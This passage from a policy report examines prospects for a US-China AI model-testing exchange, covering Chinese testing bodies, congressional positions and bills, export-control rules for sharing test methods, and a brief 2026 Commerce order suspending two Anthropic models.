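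If the two sides compared verdicts on open-weight models that both can run, the verdicts would gradually reveal the threshold. Suppose a Chinese team has ranked 15 models by hacking ability, and the American test ranks them in the same order. Learning whether the middle model is covered would let the team rule out half the possible positions of the threshold. By repeating this with the middle remaining model, the team could place the threshold between two neighbouring models after four answers. It would still not know the tasks, but it would know roughly how well a model must hack before NSA takes an interest, which is the kind of information the classification is meant to protect.

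China has published a broader system for grading risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee and the country's computer emergency centre updated in September 2025. The system covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. American officials could not say publicly how one of its grades compared with their own threshold. The American order also deals only with hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but helped someone make a pathogen would not qualify as covered.

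This difficulty also affects the incident channel. EconoTimes cited a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria for reporting incidents, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. For testers, that could mean agreeing on a separate, unclassified test and checking whether both teams got the same score. This would show them whether their methods agreed, but not at what point the other government would act.

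### China's testers and regulators

CnAISDA grew out of a campaign by well-connected scientists and policy experts, some of whom had worried about AI since the late 2010s. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses interviews and Chinese documents to show how the campaign gained ground after the Bletchley summit and the creation of the British and American institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award in computing; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. They launched CnAISDA during the Paris summit in February 2025 and described it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

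The China AI Safety and Development Association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research institutes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. This structure meant Beijing did not have to choose one institution to take charge of AI safety. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. It represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders credibly claim official support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

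CnAISDA does not test models, but some of its members do. Singer and colleagues identify CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, whose work ranges from checking for answers that damage China's image to testing whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. They caution that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, which connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. BAAI is on the US Entity List, which would make it harder for Americans to work with.

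Asia Society thinks these testers lag behind CAISI in two ways. They do not appear to work as closely with developers, and they do not seem to have the links to cyber, biological and police experts that would let them test models under classified conditions. Outside observers may not know about secret work, but an American delegation might still find no one in CnAISDA to discuss nuclear or hacking tests with.

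Several other Chinese bodies share authority over AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires developers of large language models to undergo security assessments and registers AI services before launch, so it has a power over releases that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks. But it is mainly responsible for online content, data and algorithms, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. The industry ministry handles technical standards, the science ministry funds research, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and computing infrastructure. The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security, while the Ministry of State Security deals with intelligence threats. The army tracks commercial AI through its own channel.

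The Chinese bodies that meet foreigners have little control over other agencies. The Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct them. The Commerce Ministry has more influence through export controls, but the reform commission can overrule it in sensitive cases. Above the ministries, Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), Ding Xuexiang oversees science policy and Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. If He Lifeng agreed to let Chinese testers share results, he would probably need the consent of at least one of these men.

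Personal connections partly make up for this. Xue Lan belongs to the CnAISDA group, leads a Tsinghua institute that the Foreign Ministry relies on for advice, and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. He could explain a technical proposal to officials who would otherwise not understand it, but he could not approve it.

### Could the talks create a responsible body?

One could reply that governments often build an institution only when they need one. If American officials kept asking who would discuss test methods, Beijing would eventually have to name someone. Asia Society thinks the dialogue could concentrate Chinese testing in a smaller, more powerful group of CnAISDA members, and hopes it will.

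CnAISDA's own history partly supports this reply. Foreign institutes gave Chinese experts a reason to create a counterpart, and within about 15 months of the Bletchley summit they had created a body that could attend meetings. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to have a part in global discussions, which it can have without anyone testing models or restraining developers. Pressure from the dialogue could easily produce another body that attends meetings but has no power at home.

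There is little sign of such an effect on the American side so far. In the months after the May summit, CAISI lost its director and stopped publishing evaluations. The Super Intelligence Force came about ten days after the September summit, but also within a week of Trump's meeting with the heads of AI companies, and its reported work concerns those companies. The prospect of talks may also worsen rivalry between agencies, since leading on frontier AI is more valuable to an agency if it brings a role in diplomacy with China.

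The reply is more persuasive if the two governments need only a designated team. The nuclear laboratories' exchange of the 1990s also had many supervisors in Washington, but a few named managers ran it. An exchange of test methods could probably begin the same way, with CAISI staff working under written instructions from Bessent and the security agencies. Sharing results would be harder, because someone would have to decide quickly whether a dangerous finding could leave the country.

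Asia Society expects any lasting arrangement to take at least one to two years. If that period starts in mid-2026, the new bodies would have little time to prove themselves before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### What would outlast the administration

CAISI's most visible problems are reversible. A commerce secretary could appoint a permanent director and let the centre publish again, and the White House could end an informal reporting arrangement without announcing it. A new president might do all of this within months. Staff who have left would be harder to replace, especially on the present budget.

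A bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until the bill was closer to a full House vote. The bill would make the centre's expertise more secure, but if the centre remained purely advisory, its staff would still depend on other officials to commit the government to anything.

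American authority is likely to remain divided among several agencies. Congress created NNSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office by statute, so a president can't merge them without Congress. But a president can tell one official to lead and the others to cooperate, as Trump did with Clayton, so the lack of a clear lead for testing talks with China need not last.

A later president could revoke Executive Order 14409 with a signature, but the classified benchmark it created would probably stay secret. The test questions would remain classified until an official chose to release them. That official would gain little from doing so and would be blamed if a hostile government used the material. Test questions about nuclear weapon design have stronger protection because Congress made that information secret in the Atomic Energy Act.

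In China, Xi could name a responsible body at any time. But Asia Society thinks the fragmentation of authority is deliberate, and that Xi has balanced his senior colleagues' portfolios since the 2022 party congress so that none of them controls all of AI policy. The ministries have no reason to settle the matter themselves, since each could lose influence to whichever body took charge.

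## What Congress opposes and what it can stop

Many members of Congress are hostile to Chinese AI, but they oppose different things. Some object to Americans using Chinese AI products, some to American companies selling advanced chips to China, and some to American officials discussing AI risks with Beijing. Only the last objection applies directly to a testing exchange, and it seems to have the fewest supporters.

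Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, opposes chip sales to China but accepts talks with it about AI. In late April 2026 he introduced a bill to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, with three Democrats and two Republicans as cosponsors, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The same week, he and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, asked nine AI companies how they guard against Chinese spying, according to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Two weeks later, with Trump about to meet Xi in Beijing, Banks told five senior officials that it was "wholly appropriate" for AI to be on the agenda.

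Some Democrats also do not oppose an AI channel with China but want scrutiny of chip exports. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey told Semafor in May that he was not opposed to a channel but wanted to see the details. In November he demanded that Nvidia's chief executive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testify under oath about chip exports (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

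At a March hearing on the security risks of Chinese AI and robots, Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia called the implications of new technology "profound" (Walkinshaw (2026), in *DeepSeek and Unitree Robotics*). In November he argued that the next Congress needed a continuing AI dialogue with China, because the Communist Party also "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" (Robles and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

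The Trump administration opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and agreed to the SI Dialogue, but in November it was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

These positions can still influence each other. Senator Richard Blumenthal was wary of an AI channel partly because he expected intellectual property theft, and critics of Chinese AI products accuse the companies that build them of such theft. A member of Congress who believes that accusation could easily come to oppose talks as well.

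### Republicans on the dialogue

James Lankford, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, supported the talks most clearly. He told Semafor in May that the two countries needed some dialogue about "parameters" so that there would be at least some international agreement.

Banks took a more demanding position in his May letter, which his office published in *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). He rejected an AI "grand bargain" and anything modelled on arms control, because he thinks China would cheat and inspectors would find AI harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. But he proposed a test for narrower talks, under which it is worth asking China to adopt a policy if the United States would want to adopt it for its own security even knowing that China might cheat. The test resembles Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", though Banks wants the United States to stay ahead of China in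 AI.

Talks about testing models before release would pass, because the United States would gain from finding dangerous abilities in its own models even if Chinese developers secretly skipped the testing. Telling China about weaknesses in an American model would probably fail, because Washington would not share that information without getting something in return. Giving Chinese testers access to an unreleased model would fail for the same reason.

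Banks could find some subjects too sensitive for even a discussion of testing methods. He wants the United States to be first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research, since such a system could improve itself quickly. Tests of that ability would show how close a developer was, so he might well oppose discussing them. But he also asked the administration what it would need to assess the risk of humans losing control of AI, which CAISI's official tasks don't include.

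Republicans who have publicly opposed the dialogue itself are harder to find. Banks and Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee until January, have both warned about China eroding the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*). Their concern is competition with China, and Banks at least does not think it rules out talks.

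The Shenzhen summit gave Republican critics a good opportunity to object. Hours after Trump returned, John Moolenaar of Michigan, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino of New York, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, issued a statement. According to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, they warned that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. They asked Trump to give American makers of open-weight models access to government computers and to have agencies use their products, but the report mentions no request to drop the dialogue.

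Republicans may be showing restraint partly because the dialogue is Trump's. Lankford and Banks were both commenting on his plans, before the September agreement. Their statements are not good evidence of how they would treat the same talks under a Democratic president.

### What Democrats have asked for

On 18 September 2026, six days before Xi came to the White House, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to urge a sustained AI dialogue with China. Gregory Meeks of New York, Ami Bera of California and Sara Jacobs of California led the letter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists its four aims:

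- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a standing crisis channel, also for reporting anomalous events
- action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- dialogue between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety and risks

The presidents agreed on something close to the crisis channel a week later. Shared standards and contact between researchers matter most for a testing exchange, because two governments cannot apply the same red line unless their testers measure a danger in comparable ways. However, none of the four aims includes access to models. Only about one in seven House Democrats signed the letter, which is respectable support but does not show that the party has adopted the idea.

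Five days later, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington and 16 colleagues went further, asking Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models. They also wanted technological means of verifying that both countries complied (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*).

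Cantwell and Banks could both support a first meeting of testers, but for incompatible reasons. Banks would discuss only what the United States would do anyway, which would not require verifying Chinese behaviour. Cantwell wants binding terms, and checking compliance could require each country to give the other access to its models or computing centres. Democrats might object that the small exchange Bessent described is too weak. Expanding it into the agreement the senators requested would probably lose Banks's support and conflict with Trump's opposition to global rules.

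### How Congress could stop an exchange

A statute would be the most lasting way to ban American testers from working with Chinese ones. It would have to pass both houses, usually needing 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump could veto it. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) makes the same point about any AI legislation from the new Congress.

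Congress can avoid some of these difficulties by using the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the armed forces. It has passed one every year for more than six decades, so a clause that would fail alone can become law as part of the act. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 had passed this way. A veto is also less reliable against this act. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and both houses overrode him within ten days.

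An appropriations rider would be easier to draft, because Congress could extend the Wolf Amendment to the Commerce Department, and so to CAISI, by adding a few words. The Justice Department's 2011 argument might then protect Bessent's talks, but probably not joint tests by CAISI staff.

Congress could also cut funding for CAISI, whose budget is already so small that even a modest cut would hurt. But the same staff also test Chinese models for security flaws. China's critics in Congress value that work, so a cut would be a clumsy way to stop one set of meetings.

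Notification rules don't prohibit cooperation, but opponents can use them to learn what is happening. Commerce already reports its employees' official travel to China every quarter. Since 2023, the State Department has also had to send Congress the texts of international agreements and important non-binding arrangements. The senior members of the two foreign affairs committees can request others. A written testing arrangement would probably reach Congress within weeks. That could make officials more cautious about what they put in writing, but it could also protect them from later accusations of secrecy.

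A committee can hold hearings and investigate without the consent of the other chamber or the president. It can demand an agency's emails, question its staff and publish what it finds. On 1 December the Select Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a transcribed interview (private questioning with a full record) with Nvidia's chief executive about China. Moolenaar called him "very naive" the same day (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)). A CAISI official who had spent a week with Chinese testers would have reason to fear similar treatment. Investigators could do damage without proving a leak. The nuclear laboratories' exchange collapsed after the Cox committee's inquiry.

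The Nvidia inquiries could also affect the dialogue through Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the talks and is one of the officials Kim wants to question under oath. If he had to defend himself over chips, he would have less time for the SI Dialogue and more reason to avoid looking generous to Beijing.

### The DeepSeek report and the 2026 investigation

The House created the Select Committee in 2023 to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party. On 16 April 2025 the committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to American security. The committee alleged that the company's app sent users' data to China and that its model censored answers as Chinese law requires. It also concluded that DeepSeek appeared to have built the model with stolen American technology.

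The report was bipartisan. Moolenaar released it with Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025)). It recommended that the government broaden export controls, enforce them more strictly, and prepare for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*.

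Some of its evidence was thin. To show how small the American lead had become, the summary quoted an unnamed American AI executive who put it at about three months. CAISI later measured DeepSeek as about eight months behind in May 2026, although the model it tested was newer.

SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) reports that the committee wanted new restrictions on exporting AI models to China. Such restrictions could prevent Chinese testers from getting access to an American model, but could not prevent the two sides from discussing methods. The committee also accused DeepSeek of training its models on material it had unlawfully obtained from American companies. Thorough testing produces the same record of questions and answers that distillation needs, so members who accept the committee's account could easily see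 Chinese testing of an American model as an invitation to steal it.

A year later the Select Committee and the Homeland Security Committee turned to American companies that use Chinese models. Their joint investigation covers models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). On 29 April the chairmen wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They told Airbnb that the committees were also examining "large-scale theft" by Chinese AI laboratories (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

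The letters asked why the companies had chosen Chinese models and demanded their communications with the Chinese providers (Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). A company might write to a model's developer for safety reasons, for example to report that an attacker can get past the model's safeguards. The committees have not treated such contact as wrongdoing, but companies that expect to hand over their correspondence will probably write to developers less.

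On 31 July, the two committees said they were still investigating the security and economic effects of building Chinese open-weight models into American products (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026)). Neither that announcement nor the April letters concern government talks with China.

In June the Select Committee also held a hearing on Chinese economic espionage against AI companies. Some witnesses described decades of technology theft, and others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

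In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), MacCarthy proposes using testing to settle the argument over Chinese products. He warns that Washington is moving towards a ban on Chinese models, which would be costly for the many American companies that use them. Under his proposal, a neutral body would set standards covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test every model, including Chinese ones, against them. Cloud providers and download sites could host a foreign open-weight model only after it had passed. He sees exchanging information about risks and test methods as the first step.

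This would give American businesses a reason to support shared tests, because a certificate could keep cheap Chinese models available to them. A certificate is less likely to satisfy the Select Committee. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi objected to DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state as well as to its safeguards, and those ties could remain even if a model passed every test of hacking and biology.

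### The bills and what they would forbid

None of the main laws and bills on Chinese AI expressly forbids American and Chinese officials from comparing test methods, though Senator Josh Hawley's decoupling bill would come close to forbidding private researchers from doing so.

| Measure | Latest known status | Effect on a testing exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | Law since December 2025 | Pentagon staff and contractors need a waiver to run DeepSeek and some other models; no ban on meetings |
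| Defence act for 2026, section 6604 | Law since December 2025 | Keeps DeepSeek off intelligence agencies' systems; no ban on meetings |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Introduced in both houses in June 2025; not law | Could require approval before CAISI runs a Chinese model; no ban on sharing methods |
| Hawley's decoupling bill | In the Senate Judiciary Committee since January 2025 | Would bar much joint work by companies and universities; unclear for government officials |
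| Defence bill for 2027 | Senate version in committee in June 2026 | Would tighten research security; no known ban on AI talks |

The Pentagon's restriction is the broadest already in force. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that section 1532 keeps Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean AI out of the department's systems and also applies to contractors. Its exact scope is open to interpretation. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, summarises "covered" AI as the products of DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, while the law firm Freshfields reads the definition as wider, with that corporate group as its main target.

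The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case for research, evaluations and national security testing, so Pentagon staff could still examine DeepSeek's models if they got a waiver each time. They could also need a waiver to run an automated test supplied by a Chinese team if it used a DeepSeek model to grade answers. Many tests now use one model to grade another. The section does not affect CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

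Section 6604 prohibits DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' systems and gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to draft initial standards (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). Those agencies include the National Security Agency, but it was never likely to share its hacking tests with China.

The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced in the House, would extend the restrictions across the executive branch. MeriTalk reported that agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office before using AI from companies such as DeepSeek. A federal council would publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days (EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*). Without a workable exception, CAISI might need approval to run a Chinese model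 before it could warn anyone about it, so the bill could hinder the testing that its supporters most want.

The law firm Steptoe's (2026) selective list of AI bills, updated on 3 August, shows only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, backs a bipartisan bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. He told Axios (2025) that he expected it to join a series of bills on China. In July 2026 some state attorneys general were still asking Congress for such a ban.

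Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the most restrictive bill on 29 January 2025, days after a new DeepSeek model sent American technology shares down. It would prohibit trade in AI technology with China and stop American companies from conducting AI research there or with Chinese companies (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*). It would also bar universities and researchers from knowingly collaborating with Chinese "entities of concern" or transferring related research information to them, according to PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*.

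Safety research is still AI research, so a joint paper on how to test models for biological risk could break such a law. The bill would also affect an official exchange indirectly, because CAISI relies on developers and outside researchers, who could hardly join a meeting if explaining their methods to a Chinese laboratory might be a crime. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argue that the bill risks damaging the American technical dominance it is meant to protect.

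WTFVote's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* records no action on Hawley's bill since it was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it. Like other pending bills, it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

A new restriction is more likely to come through the 2027 defence bill. PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* says the Senate version would tighten AI governance and research security, meaning rules on researchers' foreign ties. Members were still discussing export control clauses for the bill in late November.

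### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses in the elections of 3 November 2026 and take control on 3 January. They have at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1992 (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). On election night they had 53 Senate seats, including two held by independents (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*, 2026). Hashim wrote the next day in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that their Senate total might reach 56.

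With those majorities, Democrats can run every committee, but they can't make law alone. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats have 258 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need 32 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Ending Senate debate on an ordinary bill would take at least four Republican senators.

The new majority therefore could not force Trump to hold talks, and it would need Republican help to stop them by statute. It could investigate the talks, since the committee chairs and their subpoena powers also change hands (Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*).

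When Democrats take control of a chamber, the senior Democrat on each committee usually becomes its chair, though members still have to vote. On that basis, Meeks would lead House Foreign Affairs, which oversees both diplomacy and export controls, and Bera would lead its subcommittee on East Asia. Cantwell would again chair Senate Commerce, which oversees NIST and therefore CAISI. She was chair when the committee approved the 2024 bill on the AI Safety Institute. All three have signed letters asking for AI diplomacy with China.

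Adam Smith of Washington, the likely chair of the House Armed Services Committee, led a delegation to Beijing in September 2025 and called for more military contact to avoid accidents, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. Two Democrats and one Republican, Michael Baumgartner, went with him. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, a cosponsor of Banks's chip bill, is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls.

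The Select Committee's future is less certain because it is not permanent, and the new House will have to decide whether to renew it. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat on the committee, joined Smith's trip to Beijing. If Democrats renew the committee under someone with his views, it might examine Chinese companies just as closely without interfering in the dialogue. Moolenaar and Garbarino will lose the power to issue subpoenas for their investigation, though Democrats could continue it.

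Voters have given members little guidance on this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, cited its own poll of Republican voters when it welcomed the talks in May. A single poll from a supporter of the talks is weak evidence, and it predates the September agreement. Hashim found that AI decided few votes in November outside certain local races. Voters clearly did care about data centres, and passed more than 30 measures to restrict their construction. A member could probably support or oppose a quiet exchange of test methods without most constituents noticing, unless something went wrong.

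### Is the hostility durable?

Both parties in Congress distrust China as a competitor, but each is divided over talks with it about AI risk. At a Senate hearing in June, members of both parties wanted to keep the American lead in AI (Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Both parties have also backed limits on Chinese products and on chip sales. The most organised support for talks about risk comes from Democrats who are about to gain power, which weakens the common argument that Congress will obstruct cooperation whoever wins elections.

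Even a policy that both parties support may not last. In 2000 the Senate voted 83 to 15 to give China permanent normal trade relations, and presidents of both parties favoured closer economic ties. Within two decades both parties had largely abandoned that approach. By Tsebelis's reasoning, veto players can reverse a policy quickly if they change their minds together.

A restriction lasts longer once it has become law. Freshfields compares the new limits on Chinese AI to the 2019 defence act's ban on equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies, which has survived two changes of president. The DeepSeek clauses will probably last as long, because repealing them would take a majority willing to defend a Chinese company. They restrict what agencies may run on their computers but leave officials free to discuss testing.

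Opposition to talks has produced no comparable law, so for now Congress constrains an exchange mainly because officials fear how it might react. That could change quickly after a scandal. If a Chinese laboratory used an American test to improve a model's hacking ability, members who had objected only to Chinese products would have a reason to oppose the talks too. They could add CAISI to the Wolf Amendment in the next spending law, and the amendment's history suggests that later Congresses would keep renewing it.

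## Export controls as law and as bargaining

American export controls determine what American testers may tell or show their Chinese counterparts without a licence. The two governments also bargain over these controls, because China wants advanced AI chips that the United States restricts. A dispute over chips could therefore end the AI talks even if everything the testers planned to share were legal.

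### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main export rules. According to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover nearly everything in the United States and everything of American origin elsewhere, including software and technical information. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Covered items that are not on the Commerce Control List are labelled EAR99 and can usually go to China without a licence.

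An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a Chinese visitor to CAISI's offices reads unpublished source code, or an American explains a covered technique to her, BIS treats this as an export to China, usually called a deemed export. The destination depends on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so the rule also applies to a Chinese citizen who works for an American developer, but not to a Chinese-born colleague who has become a Canadian citizen.

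The most useful exception for testers concerns published material. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology and software from the rules once the public can get them and is free to pass them on. Posting them on an open website is enough. The exception also covers a draft or dataset sent to foreign co-authors with the intention of publishing it.

Open-weight models qualify for the exception because anyone can download them. A Chinese laboratory can test an American open-weight model without a licence, and an American laboratory can discuss a Chinese model's published parameters with its developer. But the exception covers only public material. If CAISI retrained an open-weight model to remove its refusals, the rules would apply to the unpublished altered version and to any private questions CAISI had used to test it.

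### What testers could hand over

Suppose CAISI's staff met testers from a Chinese university and from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Only BAAI is on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods or technology without a licence.

| What the Americans share | With the university | With BAAI |
|---|---|---|
| A published benchmark | No licence | No licence |
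| An unpublished test method | Usually no licence, unless the content is on the control list | Licence, probably refused, unless an exception applies |
| A score from an unreleased model | Probably no licence | Probably no licence for the score alone |
| Remote use of that model | Unsettled, but Commerce can forbid it | The same, with refusal more likely |
| A copy of its parameters | Licence on paper for the most advanced closed models | Licence, probably refused |

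An unpublished method may need a licence because of what the test contains. A biology test could include instructions for growing a controlled pathogen, and a hacking test could include tools for breaking into computers. BIS also restricts what Americans may do to help foreign weapons programmes and some military intelligence bodies, regardless of the item involved. Nuclear technology comes under separate rules, some run by the Energy Department. Testers would therefore need more legal advice to test for weapons risks than for most other subjects.

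A test score is easier to share under export controls, which apply to "technology", roughly meaning information needed to develop, make or use something. Learning that a model solved 40 of 100 tasks does not help anyone build or run it, but a full record of how the model broke into a network might. In practice, the developer's demand for confidentiality would probably prevent disclosure before export law did.

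The rules also exclude fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as long as the researchers intend to publish the results. If they restrict a result, the rules apply to it until the restriction ends. But responsible safety testers often keep a dangerous finding quiet while someone fixes the problem. During that period, when a warning would be most useful, sharing the finding with BAAI could require a licence.

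Standards work may offer a better route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts some technology and software released while developing or applying a technical standard, provided the standard is public or intended for publication. The exemption covers EAR99 material and explicitly includes procedures for checking whether a product meets a standard. *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended it to organisations on the Entity List. American engineers had been avoiding international standards meetings because they feared that speaking in front of Huawei's staff would break the law.

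CAISI belongs to NIST, the government's standards institute, so it could plausibly use this exemption to work with Chinese testers to draft a common method for measuring a model's biological knowledge. The exemption would not cover a private comparison of results that was not meant to produce a standard. BIS could write a similar exemption for safety testing, and the 2022 rule would be a good precedent.

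### Who put BAAI on the list

BAAI's addition to the Entity List took effect on 25 March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's official notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). Accounts of the date differ, possibly because the Biden administration listed Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and nine related companies on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office (Federal Register (2025)).

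BIS accused BAAI of trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BAAI said it was shocked and called itself a private non-profit institution (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It also pointed out that its research was public and that it took part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). BAAI did not answer the accusation about defence work in these replies, but the listing still makes a testing exchange harder because it restricts one of the few Chinese institutions that test models and already talk to foreigners about safety.

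BIS requires a licence to supply BAAI or Z.ai with any item under its rules, and presumes it will refuse one. The Americans may still hold meetings with both organisations and receive material from them, which is why CAISI could use the mathematics prompt that Z.ai supplied for its evaluation of GLM-5.2. It would also be lawful for BAAI to explain an unpublished method to CAISI and for CAISI to reply with published material, but BAAI would have little reason to continue that exchange for long.

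A listing is easier to impose than to remove. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by Treasury, can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, which makes each department a veto player on removal in Tsebelis's terms. Removals can happen when leaders want them. The notice that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, to make joint research on energy easier. But Washington was seeking closer ties with India, and departments would have feared less blame for helping an Indian organisation than for helping a Chinese laboratory accused of military work.

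### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could use export controls to shut off an AI model as well as to restrict chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Hsiao's *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June and barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone.

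The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether foreign employees and contractors could still reach the models through other software, such as coding tools (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the reason for the export controls. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak that had found a few minor software flaws already known to others. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). MacCarthy thinks officials acted partly because they suspected that Chinese organisations could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure.

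The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce lifted them on 30 June after a review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

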